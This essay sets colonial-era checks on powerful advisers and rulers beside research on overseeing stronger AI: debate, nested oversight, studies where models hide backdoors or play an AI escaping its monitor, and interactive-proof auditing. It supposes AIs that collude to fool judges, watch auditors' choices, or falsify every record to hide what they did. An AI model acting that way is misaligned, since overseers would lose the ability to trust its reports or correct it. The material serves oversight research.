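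Chulalongkorn gave other posts to men from several countries. Britons advised on finance, Germans built railways, and a Dane, Andreas de Richelieu, was among his commanders when French gunboats forced their way up the river towards Bangkok in July 1893. If an adviser favoured his own country, colleagues from other countries had a reason to report it. The arrangement did not give Siam military strength, and by October it had ceded the land east of the Mekong to France. Siam stayed independent, but the advisers deserve only part of the credit, because Britain and France also found a buffer between their colonies convenient.

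Qing China let foreigners run a branch of its administration, the Chinese Maritime Customs Service. The service began in Shanghai in 1854. A rebellion had driven out the Qing customs officials, and foreign consuls agreed with the local authorities on a board of foreign inspectors. The service's first Inspector-General, the Briton Horatio Nelson Lay, bought a fleet of steamships in England for the Qing to use against the Taiping rebels. He arranged for the fleet's British commander to take orders only through Lay, who could refuse to pass them on. The Qing government rejected those terms and dismissed Lay in 1863.

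His successor, Robert Hart, held the post until his death in 1911. Hart told his foreign staff in 1864 that they were servants of the Chinese government, and in 1885 he turned down the post of British minister in Beijing to stay on. During his tenure the service assessed the duty but did not collect it. Merchants paid it into banks under Chinese officials, so Beijing received two accounts of the same money.

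Hart's honesty had limited value to China. Officials could rely on his staff to tell them whether a merchant had paid, but that didn't help them raise the tariff, which treaties signed after lost wars held to about 5%. After 1911 the next Inspector-General, Francis Aglen, took charge of the money itself, largely to secure the repayment of foreign loans. In 1927 the Beijing government dismissed him for refusing its order to collect an additional tax, and another Briton replaced him.

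Pay explains some of the difference between these advisers. China and Siam paid Hart and Rolin-Jaequemyns, whereas Helm's mission supported him, so Lobengula had no salary he could withhold. The Qing had earlier gone further at Canton, where the emperor put customs in the hands of a bondservant of his own household, who depended on his favour and sent the revenue straight to court. But if Galbraith is right about Helm, money did not lead him astray, and a salary from the king might not have changed his advice.

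Lobengula also had many competing advisers. Rhodes could win them over because they wanted shares of the same minerals, and he could hand those shares out. Siam's advisers held salaried posts in separate ministries. Their home countries could not merge as two mining syndicates could, although Britain and France made agreements over Siam in 1896 and 1904.

Lobengula also had the power to punish. He ordered the killing of Lotshe, an induna who had supported the concession, along with Lotshe's family and followers, more than 300 people in all. Yet he kept using Helm, presumably because he had no interpreter he trusted more. The Qing, by contrast, could dismiss Lay because Hart was ready to replace him.

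### AI that checks other AI

People facing a very capable AI could likewise use a second AI to advise them on the first. In a method called debate, two AIs defend opposite answers to a question in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge can tell which AI is right even without being able to find the answer alone. Debate is loosely related to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover.

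In nested oversight, people start with a model they trust and have it supervise a somewhat stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model supervises the next, and so on. Greenblatt and Stastny's plan for deferring to AI is similar, since each generation of AIs is supposed to make its successor more trustworthy.

To estimate how far such a chain could reach, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They gave each model a separate Elo score for each role. Elo is the rating system of chess. If the Guard's score is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

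$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal scores give the Guard an even chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

A model's score in a particular game depends on its general ability, $g$, for which Engels and colleagues used a public ranking of chatbots. They assume that the relation has two plateaus:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

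Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play at all, like a toddler at chess, so small improvements don't help. Above $g_2$, it has mastered the game and further ability adds nothing, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Between the two, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill at the game. A simple counting game with a known best strategy showed roughly this pattern. The upper plateau helps a weak overseer who can reach it, because a stronger opponent then gains no further advantage.

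They then studied four games closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides what happens. In Debate, the debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard.

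Debate's results were encouraging on the main set of questions, because more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini's score rose steeply with general ability, while the Guard's hardly rose. This was because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, though those backdoors were no harder to spot.

A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a Guard leads a Houdini of equal general ability by 200 points, and both scores rise one for one with general ability. A Houdini 500 general points above the Guard then leads by 300 points in the game, and the Guard wins 15% of the time. If people add one intermediate model halfway, each Guard trails by only 50 points and wins 43% of the time, so both steps succeed 18% of the time. With two evenly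 spaced intermediate models, each Guard wins 55% of the time, but all three steps succeed only 16% of the time.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps for each game, oversight across a gap of 400 general points would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate's higher rate is mostly due to its baseline, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The researchers tested only single steps and extrapolated the figures for whole chains from fitted lines. Their models date from early 2025 or before and were deceptive only because they were prompted to be.

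Repeating the process adds to the risk. If each round of oversight has a probability $p$ of failing for good, and rounds come at intervals of $\tau$, the time until the chance of keeping control falls to one half is

$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With a 10% risk per round and one new generation of AI a year, that is about six and a half years.

### When a weak judge gains from an argument

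Later experiments looked more closely at what a critic adds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model then acted as critic, saying whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was a judge that heard only the argument for the solution.

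The critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings of models, by 14 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, though in one pairing a simpler prompt halved the gain. The critic made no difference in the other two. Critics helped where they were better than the judge at telling right from wrong answers and the judge checked what they said, but Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. It had done so in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one, because it had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

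The indunas had a similar experience. When two missionaries contradicted Helm about prices, the indunas learned only that someone was lying. But Mzisi gave them a question they could think through themselves. On the programming problems, the version with a second adviser arguing for its own solution did not do as well as the version with a critic, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Similarly, a fourth official recommending Rudd would not have helped Lobengula.

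*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a more cooperative arrangement, using 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had at first disagreed. Weak judges were right 49.2% of the time when each model had to defend its first answer, and 62.1% of the time when the models could discuss the disputed point and change their answers. Judges who read the models' separate opinions, with no discussion, were right 57.0% of the time, so on average debate did worse than no discussion. Stronger judges, however, did slightly better with debate.

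In the cooperative version, the judge had little to decide because the two models agreed by the end in at least 96% of cases. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Since judges were right only 62% of the time overall, more than a third of the answers they accepted must have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honest, and acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable if the models are not.

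### Project Deal

An AI can also act for people instead of advising them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. In December 2025 Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how their agent should bargain. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in an office chat channel without consulting the employees again.

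The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel and did not tell participants what differed between them. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants exchanged goods afterwards for only one version, an all-Opus market that produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

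People made about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05 and would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.030 for sellers and 0.015 for buyers). In one case, the same two people traded the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

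Instructions mattered much less than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Buyers who gave their agents the same instruction did not pay less.

Participants then rated the fairness of the deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was the midpoint and a score near either end meant that one side had done badly. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that chance could easily produce. They could see all four sets of results when they ranked them. A real client would see only one set and would have even less chance of noticing the difference.

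The evidence on prices is stronger than the evidence that people failed to notice. Twenty-eight people are too few to reveal a modest preference, and only 52 finished the whole survey. An average near the middle of a two-sided scale could also hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions. The price figures may exaggerate Opus's effect, because agents chose their own trades and, as Anthropic notes, Opus may have found better opportunities. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, trading cheap goods with colleagues in a market where nobody had much reason to cheat.

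Haiku was worse at the job and its owners didn't clearly see the difference, though nothing in the experiment suggests that it was disloyal. Lobengula worried about whose side Helm was on, but even someone with a loyal agent can lose steadily to people with more capable ones.

### Shared errors and shared interests

Maund's employers were Rhodes's rivals until he negotiated a merger, but two copies of the same AI model start with the same training and probably many of the same mistakes. When Elasky and colleagues used one model as both proposer and critic, most of the critic's errors were approvals of wrong answers. Shared blind spots would produce that pattern, although the researchers did not test a critic from another developer for comparison.

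Jiang and colleagues paired models from different companies but kept only questions that exactly one of the two answered correctly. The judge therefore never saw a question that both models got wrong in the same way, so the results cannot show how common such shared errors are. These errors would be the most dangerous in ordinary use, because the person in charge would see two advisers agree and have no reason to look further.

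The AIs' interests could also coincide. Engels and colleagues caution that their form of debate assumes the debaters will really oppose each other, and that advanced AIs might collaborate to deceive the judge. Following Chulalongkorn's approach might mean taking the checker from a competing developer and preventing it from conferring with the AI it checks. If the advisers are honest, keeping them apart can make judges less accurate. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, judges' accuracy was about five percentage points lower when they read two separate opinions than when their advisers talked to each other. Someone who doubts the advisers' honesty might accept that loss.

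An employer can at least test a checker before relying on it. Elasky and colleagues recommend trying it on problems with known answers, to see whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what it says. The midwife whose ward the budget AI closed could similarly ask another company's AI to review old forecasts for her town, then compare its verdicts with the birth register. Such a test would expose an incompetent checker but would be less useful against a disloyal one, which could be accurate wherever she was able to check, as Helm was about the wording of the concession.

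## Checking a ruler through its own records

A government that taxes, trades and keeps prisoners has to record what it does, mostly so that its own officials and creditors have reliable figures. Its subjects can sometimes use the same figures to check it without trusting an interpreter or adviser. In the 1870s an Indian businessman used British trade returns to argue that Britain was impoverishing India. Around 1900 an employee of a Liverpool shipping line worked out from cargoes that King Leopold II of Belgium was running the Congo on forced labour. Native American landholders and former British colonies later tried to do the same with their rulers, but the records were in disorder, hidden or burnt.

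### Naoroji's calculation

Dadabhai Naoroji, a cotton trader and politician from Bombay, helped found the East India Association in London. He set out his case in speeches there, including "Poverty of India" in 1876, and took most of his numbers from returns that the British Parliament had printed.

Naoroji began with what a country normally receives for its exports. Merchants sell the goods abroad at a profit and bring home goods of greater value, so imports should exceed exports. Between 1858 and 1870 the United Kingdom imported £3,608 million and exported £2,875 million, an excess of about 25%. The excess was about 29% for British North America and 15% for Australia. He assumed the lowest of these rates for India.

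From 1835 to 1872 India exported about £1,120 million of goods. It also borrowed about £150 million abroad, for public debt and railways, and this money should have arrived as additional imports. India's actual imports came to about £943 million. In millions of pounds, the shortfall was

$$1{,}120 \times 1.15 + 150 - 943 = 495$$

which Naoroji rounded to £500 million. Leaving out railway interest, he found that the yearly shortfall had risen from £5.3 million in the late 1830s to £27.4 million in the early 1870s.

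Naoroji thought the money had gone to Britain. India's government paid salaries, pensions and other expenses in England, and British officials and merchants in India sent their savings home. India covered all this with exports for which it got nothing back. Naoroji called this a drain and believed it took as much as a quarter of India's yearly tax revenue, according to The 1991 Project (2024).

Naoroji also used prison accounts. In the Central Provinces, officials recorded that food and clothing for a prisoner cost 31 rupees a year. To find the cost for an average person, he assumed that 66% of the population were adults, that half of the children cost half as much as an adult, and that the youngest cost nothing:

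$$\frac{66 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 17 + 0 \times 17}{100} \approx \frac{3}{4}$$

An average inhabitant therefore needed about 23 rupees a year to live as well as a convict, but Naoroji estimated the province's production at about 22 rupees a head. The officials who added up the cost of prison meals were hardly thinking about what it implied for people outside prison.

### Was it a drain?

Some of the first objections were about the arithmetic. The directors of the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858, had told Parliament that silver regularly made up the difference. Naoroji replied that the trade returns contradicted them. A witness named Laing told a parliamentary committee that many countries export more to one partner than they import from it, and settle the balance through third countries. Naoroji pointed out that his figures covered India's trade with the whole world.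 When another witness said that the United States had an even larger export surplus, Naoroji collected American figures going back to 1795 and found that the country had imported more than it exported over the years he could use.

He had less success with papers that the government had not published. By 1893 he was a member of the House of Commons, and Hansard records that the government refused to release a confidential note he had asked for. Hansard also records his request two years later for the calculations behind Lord Cromer's official 1882 estimate of Indian incomes.

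About a third of Naoroji's £500 million depends on his assumption about profits. Without it, the shortfall is still £327 million. It is harder to tell whether India got anything in exchange, because the trade returns look the same whether or not an official's work was worth the pension India paid him in London.

*Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco, 2020) recounts that later historians have argued mostly about this. Morris D. Morris argued in 1963 that low productivity and political instability had held India back, and that British rule had brought order and transport. Tirthankar Roy considers the drain hard to define and even harder to measure, and explains India's poverty by a lasting excess of labour over land and capital. Irfan Habib complained that an economic history in Morris's tradition studied a colonial economy but overlooked colonialism. A lecture in the Reserve Bank of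 India's bulletin takes the middle position that about half of the charges were a transfer for which India received nothing.

Nogues-Marco used the East India Company's budgets for 1757 to 1858, mostly before the years Naoroji covered. She found a drain through land taxes, spending on the army and administration, and exports that Britain did not pay for, but left its effect on India's development to further research. Her study was possible because Parliament had forced the Company to report its revenues and debts every year. The budgets still have gaps. In 1813 Parliament ordered the Company to separate its trading accounts from its governing accounts, but the Company and its supervisors bargained over where each item belonged, and historians still can't tell which debts came from which activity. Nobody recorded bribes or private plunder in the books, so her figures cover only the transfers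 that British law allowed.

According to *Agrarian Inequalities in Colonial UP*, Naoroji's papers started a debate in both India and England. In 1886 he presided over the second session of the Indian National Congress. The Congress later adopted his theory, and Gandhi's movement drew on it in the 1940s. The theory was a slow check on the government, since India did not become independent until 71 years after "Poverty of India".

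### Morel and the Congo

In 1885 the European powers recognised the Congo Free State, with Leopold as its personal sovereign, on terms that included free trade and the protection of its inhabitants. By 1892 his decrees had made the rubber and ivory in most of the country the property of the state or its chosen companies, so Africans who sold them to independent traders counted as poachers.

Edmund Morel headed the Congo department of Elder Dempster, the British shipping line that carried cargo for Leopold's Congo Free State. In 1897 he defended the state in a newspaper. But his job took him regularly to the docks at Antwerp, where ships arrived full of rubber and ivory and left carrying mostly officers, firearms and ammunition. "Nothing was going in to pay for what was coming out," he wrote, as quoted in The Brussels Times' *The men who exposed the horrors of Leopold's Congo*.

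In *King Leopold's Rule in Africa* (1904), Morel made the argument from the state's published statistics for 1899 to 1902.

| Congo Free State, 1899–1902 | £ |
|---|---:|
| Exports (rubber made up 6,146,973 of this) | 7,360,130 |
| Imports | 3,529,317 |
| Less supplies for the administration and Europeans | 1,800,000 |
| Less goods to pay soldiers | 260,000 |
| Less goods to pay hired workers | 576,000 |
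| Imports left to pay for the exports | 893,317 |

On these figures, the people who gathered the rubber and other produce received goods worth about 12% of its value. Morel concluded that tens of thousands of people would not keep doing such hard work for so little unless someone forced them.

The deductions are partly guesswork. Morel calculated the figure for hired workers by assuming that there were 30,000, each paid ten francs a month. But even if the gatherers had received everything that entered the country, including the railway parts and the officers' drink, they would have had less than half the value of what left. Over the same years, Sierra Leone imported £2.0 million of goods and exported £1.1 million of produce. Lagos exported about 11% more than it imported, so an export surplus alone proves little, but the Congo exported more than twice as much as it imported.

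Morel's argument has the same form as Naoroji's, but it is harder to rebut by saying that the ruler gave good government in return. Morel had already allowed for the cost of government, and the rubber gatherers were still paid almost nothing.

The flows were hard to fake because rubber is bulky and had to leave on ships that Leopold did not own, for a port where buyers weighed and paid for it. He also had reasons to report large exports, because his state was borrowing money and its official bulletin cited growing trade as proof of good government. The state still understated its exports. Morel found large quantities of rubber and ivory in the ships' manifests that were missing from the official statistics, so the true imbalance was even larger than the published one. To hide the imbalance, officials would have had to invent imports, but Morel's employer had records of what its ships had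 carried.

Missionaries had been reporting murders and severed hands in the Congo for years, and defenders of the state had answered that individuals commit crimes in every colony. But a few bad officials could not explain four years of trade figures for the whole territory. The figures couldn't show how the state made people work. Evidence of that came from Roger Casement, the British consul, who travelled up the river in 1903. Morel quotes a case from Casement's report in which three men delivered seven kilos of rubber worth about £2 and received goods worth less than a shilling. According to the same report, one company had used 72,000 cartridges in three years to produce rubber, which fits the cargoes Morel had seen leaving Antwerp.

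The British government published the report in *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (Casement, 1904). The volume opens with a letter from Lord Cromer, whose calculations Naoroji had wanted to see. Cromer had sailed up the Nile along the Congo's frontier and seen many villages on the British side but none on the Congo side.

The volume also contains the Congo government's reply of September 1903 to British complaints, written before Morel's table appeared. The government argued that Africans had no money and so paid their taxes in labour, that this came to no more than forty hours a month, and that the state paid them for it. It added that the campaign had begun only when exports started to grow, from 10 million francs in 1895 to 50 million in 1902. The Spectator (1903) considered the reply substantially an admission that the labour was compulsory, which left only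 the hours and the pay in dispute. Belgium's prime minister had already told parliament in July that the Africans were not entitled to anything and that what they received was "a veritable gratuity".

Morel published his first articles on the subject in 1900. After a long campaign in Britain and elsewhere, Belgium took the Congo from Leopold in 1908. Letters in the Congo Reform Association's *The Present State of the Congo Question* (1912) show that the reformers were still pressing the British Foreign Office over conditions there in March 1912. They ended their campaign in 1913. Lösing's *A 'Crisis of Whiteness' in the 'Heart of Darkness'* reports that historians disagree about how much they achieved. Roger Louis and Jean Stengers pointed to a decline in the companies' murderous methods of getting rubber, but Robert Harms thought the wild rubber had simply run out. Forced labour and flogging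 continued under Belgian rule.

### Cobell and the missing accounts

Morel could compare the state's figures with a shipping company's, but Native Americans whose land the United States government held in trust had no comparable second source. The government managed the land, collected the income and credited it to Individual Indian Money accounts, which the Department of the Interior kept. In 1996 a group of account holders led by Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker from Montana, sued officials for failing to keep track of the money. They wanted an accounting, a full statement of what had come in and where it had gone.

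A 1994 law gave the account holders a right to an accounting. The trial court found that the Interior Department was in continuing breach of its duty, but that a full accounting was impossible because Congress would never pay for it. It awarded the account holders $455.6 million instead, according to Courthouse News' *U.S. Ordered to Account for Indian Land Royalties*. The government appealed, and in its brief the U.S. Department of Justice (2009) denied that the law required an accounting costing billions of dollars and that a shortage of funds made an accounting impossible.

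In July 2009 the appeals court, in an opinion by Chief Judge Sentelle, threw out the award and the finding of impossibility. The passage quoted in Turtle Talk's *D.C. Circuit Requires Interior to Make Accounting & Vacates Trial Court Order* (2009) explains that the account holders still had their right to an accounting, and that the trial court could approve a plan that made good use of limited money. So no final ruling held that the accounts could not be reconstructed, but after thirteen years of litigation the account holders still did not have the statement they had asked for.

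They settled for $3.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012) lists $1.4 billion for the account holders and $2 billion for consolidating land whose ownership had become split among many people. Congress authorised the settlement in December 2010, and it became final in November 2012.

It is hard to judge whether the account holders did well out of the settlement. One of them objected that it might pay some people too little. In May 2012 Judge Judith Rogers answered that Interior's own historical accounting had found only minor errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congressionally Approved Settlement Seen As Fair End to Lengthy Indian Trust Dispute* (2012). That is evidence against large-scale theft, but Interior was checking its books against its own papers. If an official had leased a family's land for half of what it was worth, the lease,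 the receipt and the account could still all match.

The law required the trustee to account for the money, so the account holders could obtain a large payment without first proving what had happened to it. Few subjects of an empire had a similar legal protection.

### Operation Legacy

As its colonies approached independence, the British government told departing officials to destroy sensitive papers or send them to Britain. Historians call this programme Operation Legacy. Officials burned files in India and Malaya, threw Ugandan records into Lake Victoria and dumped papers from Sarawak in the South China Sea, according to Imperial & Global Forum's *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past* (2025). They also altered some of the files they left behind.

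Their instructions in Kenya were preferably to destroy documents rather than remove them, and to leave no trace of either the documents or the burning. Transcend Media Service's *Britain Destroyed Records of Colonial Crimes* reports that they were to break up the ashes. If they could not burn the papers, they could sink them in weighted crates, far from the coast and in deep water without currents. Historians know about these instructions because a few copies survived.

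The files that reached Britain ended up at Hanslope Park, a government site near Milton Keynes. In 2009 a group of elderly Kenyans sued the Foreign Office over abuse under colonial rule, including rape and castration, and officials denied having any relevant documents. Vice's *Here's What the British Government Has Been Hiding from You* reports that the Foreign Office admitted in 2011 to holding 1,500 Kenyan files, and later to about 20,000 files from 37 former colonies. According to the Foreign Office's *Colonial administration files*, the foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament on 5 May 2011 that an internal review of the matter was complete. The National Archives began releasing the files in 2012.

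The Foreign Office said it had not known the files existed. Imperial & Global Forum's *Covering Up the Dark Side of Decolonisation* (2013) recounts the historian David Anderson's reply that an archive can easily misplace one file, but not a hundred feet of them. The later discovery of another 1.2 million files at the same site made the Foreign Office's explanation even harder to believe. A historian writing for History Workshop also distrusted the release itself, finding it incredible that the hidden archive held no sensitive files from British Guiana, where British troops had overthrown an elected government in 1953.

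The British Foreign Office admitted to having the files of Kenya's colonial government 47 years after the country became independent. Historians can still see only the files that officials chose to keep, and they can't estimate what share of the total these are because nobody knows how many were burned.

### What made some records usable

Naoroji and Morel both relied on figures that the ruler needed for purposes other than satisfying its critics. Parliament wanted to know what the Company owed, and prison officials had to budget for food. False figures would have caused trouble for the people who used them. By contrast, the Congo government gave its figure of forty hours a month in answer to an accusation, and had little to lose if the figure was false.

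A ruler's own records mostly expose conduct that the ruler sees no need to hide. Leopold's officials were proud of their exports, and the East India Company recorded its lawful transfers but not its employees' bribes. A ruler that learns how critics use its figures may also stop publishing them or falsify them.

A second set of figures from someone else helps, because a single keeper can make a false account perfectly consistent, as in the example of the underpriced lease. Morel could compare the Congo's statistics with manifests in Liverpool, and Beijing could check Robert Hart's customs figures against the banks'.

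Someone on the weaker side also has to be able to read the figures. Naoroji was a trader and knew what a balance of trade should look like. The Congo's rubber gatherers knew what they received for a basket but could not find out what it sold for in Antwerp. They depended on an outsider who happened to work for the right company and to care about what he saw.

These checks fail if the ruler can destroy the only copy of the records. Parliament had printed the returns that Naoroji used, so no official could have recalled every copy. But the government that the Kenyan files incriminated also had custody of them.

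In the midwife example, the AI that writes the national budget does badly by these standards if its log is the only record, because it writes the log for the citizens who check on it and also stores the log itself. Records that hospitals and suppliers need for their own work would be better evidence. If the AI claims to have moved the ward's money to the ambulance service, the midwife could compare the budget with the drivers' payroll, the fuel bills and the number of ambulances that turn up.

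That works only while other people keep those records. An AI that ran much of public and economic life might also run the payroll, the fuel company's accounts and the vehicle register. It could then make all of them agree, changing millions of entries faster than colonial offices could burn their files. Physical counts would become more important, because counting the ambulances could reveal a false total even when all the records matched.

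People could also require the AI to copy each entry, as it is written, to an archive that the AI cannot alter. Anyone could then detect a later change or deletion by comparing the records with the archive, though not an entry that was false from the start. Somebody would still have to make the comparison. The Congo's trade statistics were public before Morel used them, but critics of the Free State had apparently never thought to compare imports with exports.

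## What a weaker party can verify in principle

People can compare records only if someone other than the ruler keeps a set. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied a harder case, where the weaker party has no second source and can only question the stronger one and test its answers. This is enough to verify some claims, even when the weaker party could never follow the reasoning behind them.

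### Questioning a wizard

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier can do only quick calculations but can choose questions at random. The procedure is complete if an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true statement. It is sound if no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

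Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) illustrates how a weaker party can check a stronger one's claim with a wizard, Merlin, and a sceptical king, Arthur. Merlin shows Arthur two networks, each with about 10,000 points joined by lines, and claims that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. Arthur cannot try every relabelling, because the list would not fit in the observable universe. Instead he privately tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks Merlin which one it was. If Merlin's claim is true, he can always tell. If it is false, the shuffled copy gives him no clue and he is right half the time. When Arthur repeats the test 20 times, the chance that Merlin guesses correctly every time is about one in a million.

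Arthur ends up almost certain that the networks differ but does not know how, because Merlin told him only which one he had picked. He also cannot convince anyone else, because he could have made up the conversation. Citizens who checked an AI this way would each have to question it themselves or trust someone who had, and they would have no reasons to give one another in a public debate.

The test also fails if Merlin can see into Arthur's study, because he could then answer correctly even if the networks were identical. An AI that ran a country's computers might be able to see its auditors' choices in the same way. They would do better to pick which accounts to inspect by rolling dice than by using software the AI maintained, because the AI could know the software's picks in advance.

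A 1992 theorem shows that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take exponentially long. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that such results assume the problem has a complete mathematical description. The correctness of a long legal contract has no such description, because it depends on what lawyers think of each passage. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single prover works for all tasks that depend on outside answers of this kind. If the result depends on every one of a thousand human judgements, the verifier has to check them all.

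One response is debate between two AIs, which relies on one of them being truthful. Chen and colleagues instead found methods that need only one AI, provided that a small share of wrong judgements would not change the result. In one method, the AI first sends checksums, which are short codes calculated from all the judgements it relied on. These make it hard for the AI to alter its judgements later to suit the verifier's questions. The verifier then checks a few of the judgements at random. In the most efficient version, the number to check depends on the share of errors the result can withstand and hardly at all on the size of the task. People can often make a task more tolerant of errors by putting each question to several experts and taking the majority answer.

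### Checking a plan at random

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) put a person in the verifier's role and allow for human mistakes. In their main example, an AI has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before talking to the AI, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet for that claim to be true, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. For each check, she draws one requirement at random, asks the AI to point to the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it if enough checks pass. She can ask other questions, but a passed check counts as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing a false claim.

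Let $q$ be the most likely that a false claim is to pass a check that the organiser does correctly, and $c$ the least likely that she is to do it correctly. A false claim then passes a single check with a probability of at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1-q)$$

and passes $n$ checks in a row with a probability of at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$. This holds whatever the AI answers, even if it adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

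Suppose a plan has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one. A check of one requirement at random misses the fault 98% of the time. To bring the chance of missing it below 5%, the checker needs 149 independent checks, since $0.98^{149} \approx 0.049$. Now suppose the checker never overlooks a fault in a requirement it checks, but wrongly reports a fault 1% of the time when there is none. A plan with no faults would pass all 149 checks only about 22% of the time ($0.99^{149}$), so the checker would reject most good plans. The test works much better against plans with many faults.

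| Requirements broken, out of 50 | Chance that one check misses | Checks needed | Chance that a sound plan survives |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 98% | 149 | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 29 | 75% |
| 10 | 80% | 14 | 87% |

Going through the list once would be a better way to find a single fault. That takes 50 checks, and a sound plan passes them all about 61% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who does 90% of her checks correctly. She would need 332 random checks, but one pass through the list would be enough if she made no mistakes. Random checks are therefore good at catching carelessness and widespread cheating, but a short review would be unlikely to catch a dishonest planner who needed to break only one rule.

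A cleverly designed check can catch a single fault much more often. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, and reports the result as $C$. If $C$ has 400 entries and one is wrong, a person who recalculates one entry at random will miss the error 399 times in 400. In a test invented by Rusins Freivalds, the verifier instead writes down a random column of zeros and ones, $t$, and checks whether

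$$A(Bt) = Ct$$

The ones in $t$ select which columns of $C$ to add, so a single wrong entry makes the total wrong whenever $t$ selects its column, which happens half the time. Each test has at least an even chance of exposing any number of errors, and five tests together miss them at most about 3% of the time. For tables of 1,000 rows and columns, five tests take about 30 million additions and multiplications, while redoing the calculation takes 2 billion.

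Computer scientists can rewrite any formal mathematical proof so that a reader needs to look at only 10 or 20 randomly chosen bits to be confident that it is valid. This method could check the arithmetic in a national budget, but not whether the ambulances listed in the budget exist.

Questioning is much less reliable without such structure. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another without a set procedure. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of the wrong first answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67% of the right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was correct. Both models are well behind the current ones, and nobody has measured how reliably people would do the checks.

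### Machine-checked mathematics

A weak verifier can check a far stronger prover most thoroughly in mathematics. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need five months to finish. Nobody has to read it to check the proof, because the computer's check doesn't depend on the competence or honesty of whoever wrote the steps.

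People still have to check a few things themselves, including whether the formal statement matches the theorem they meant. Lean would also have accepted a proof from Claude that covered only $n = 4$, a case Fermat himself settled. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. The statement is short enough for any mathematician to read.

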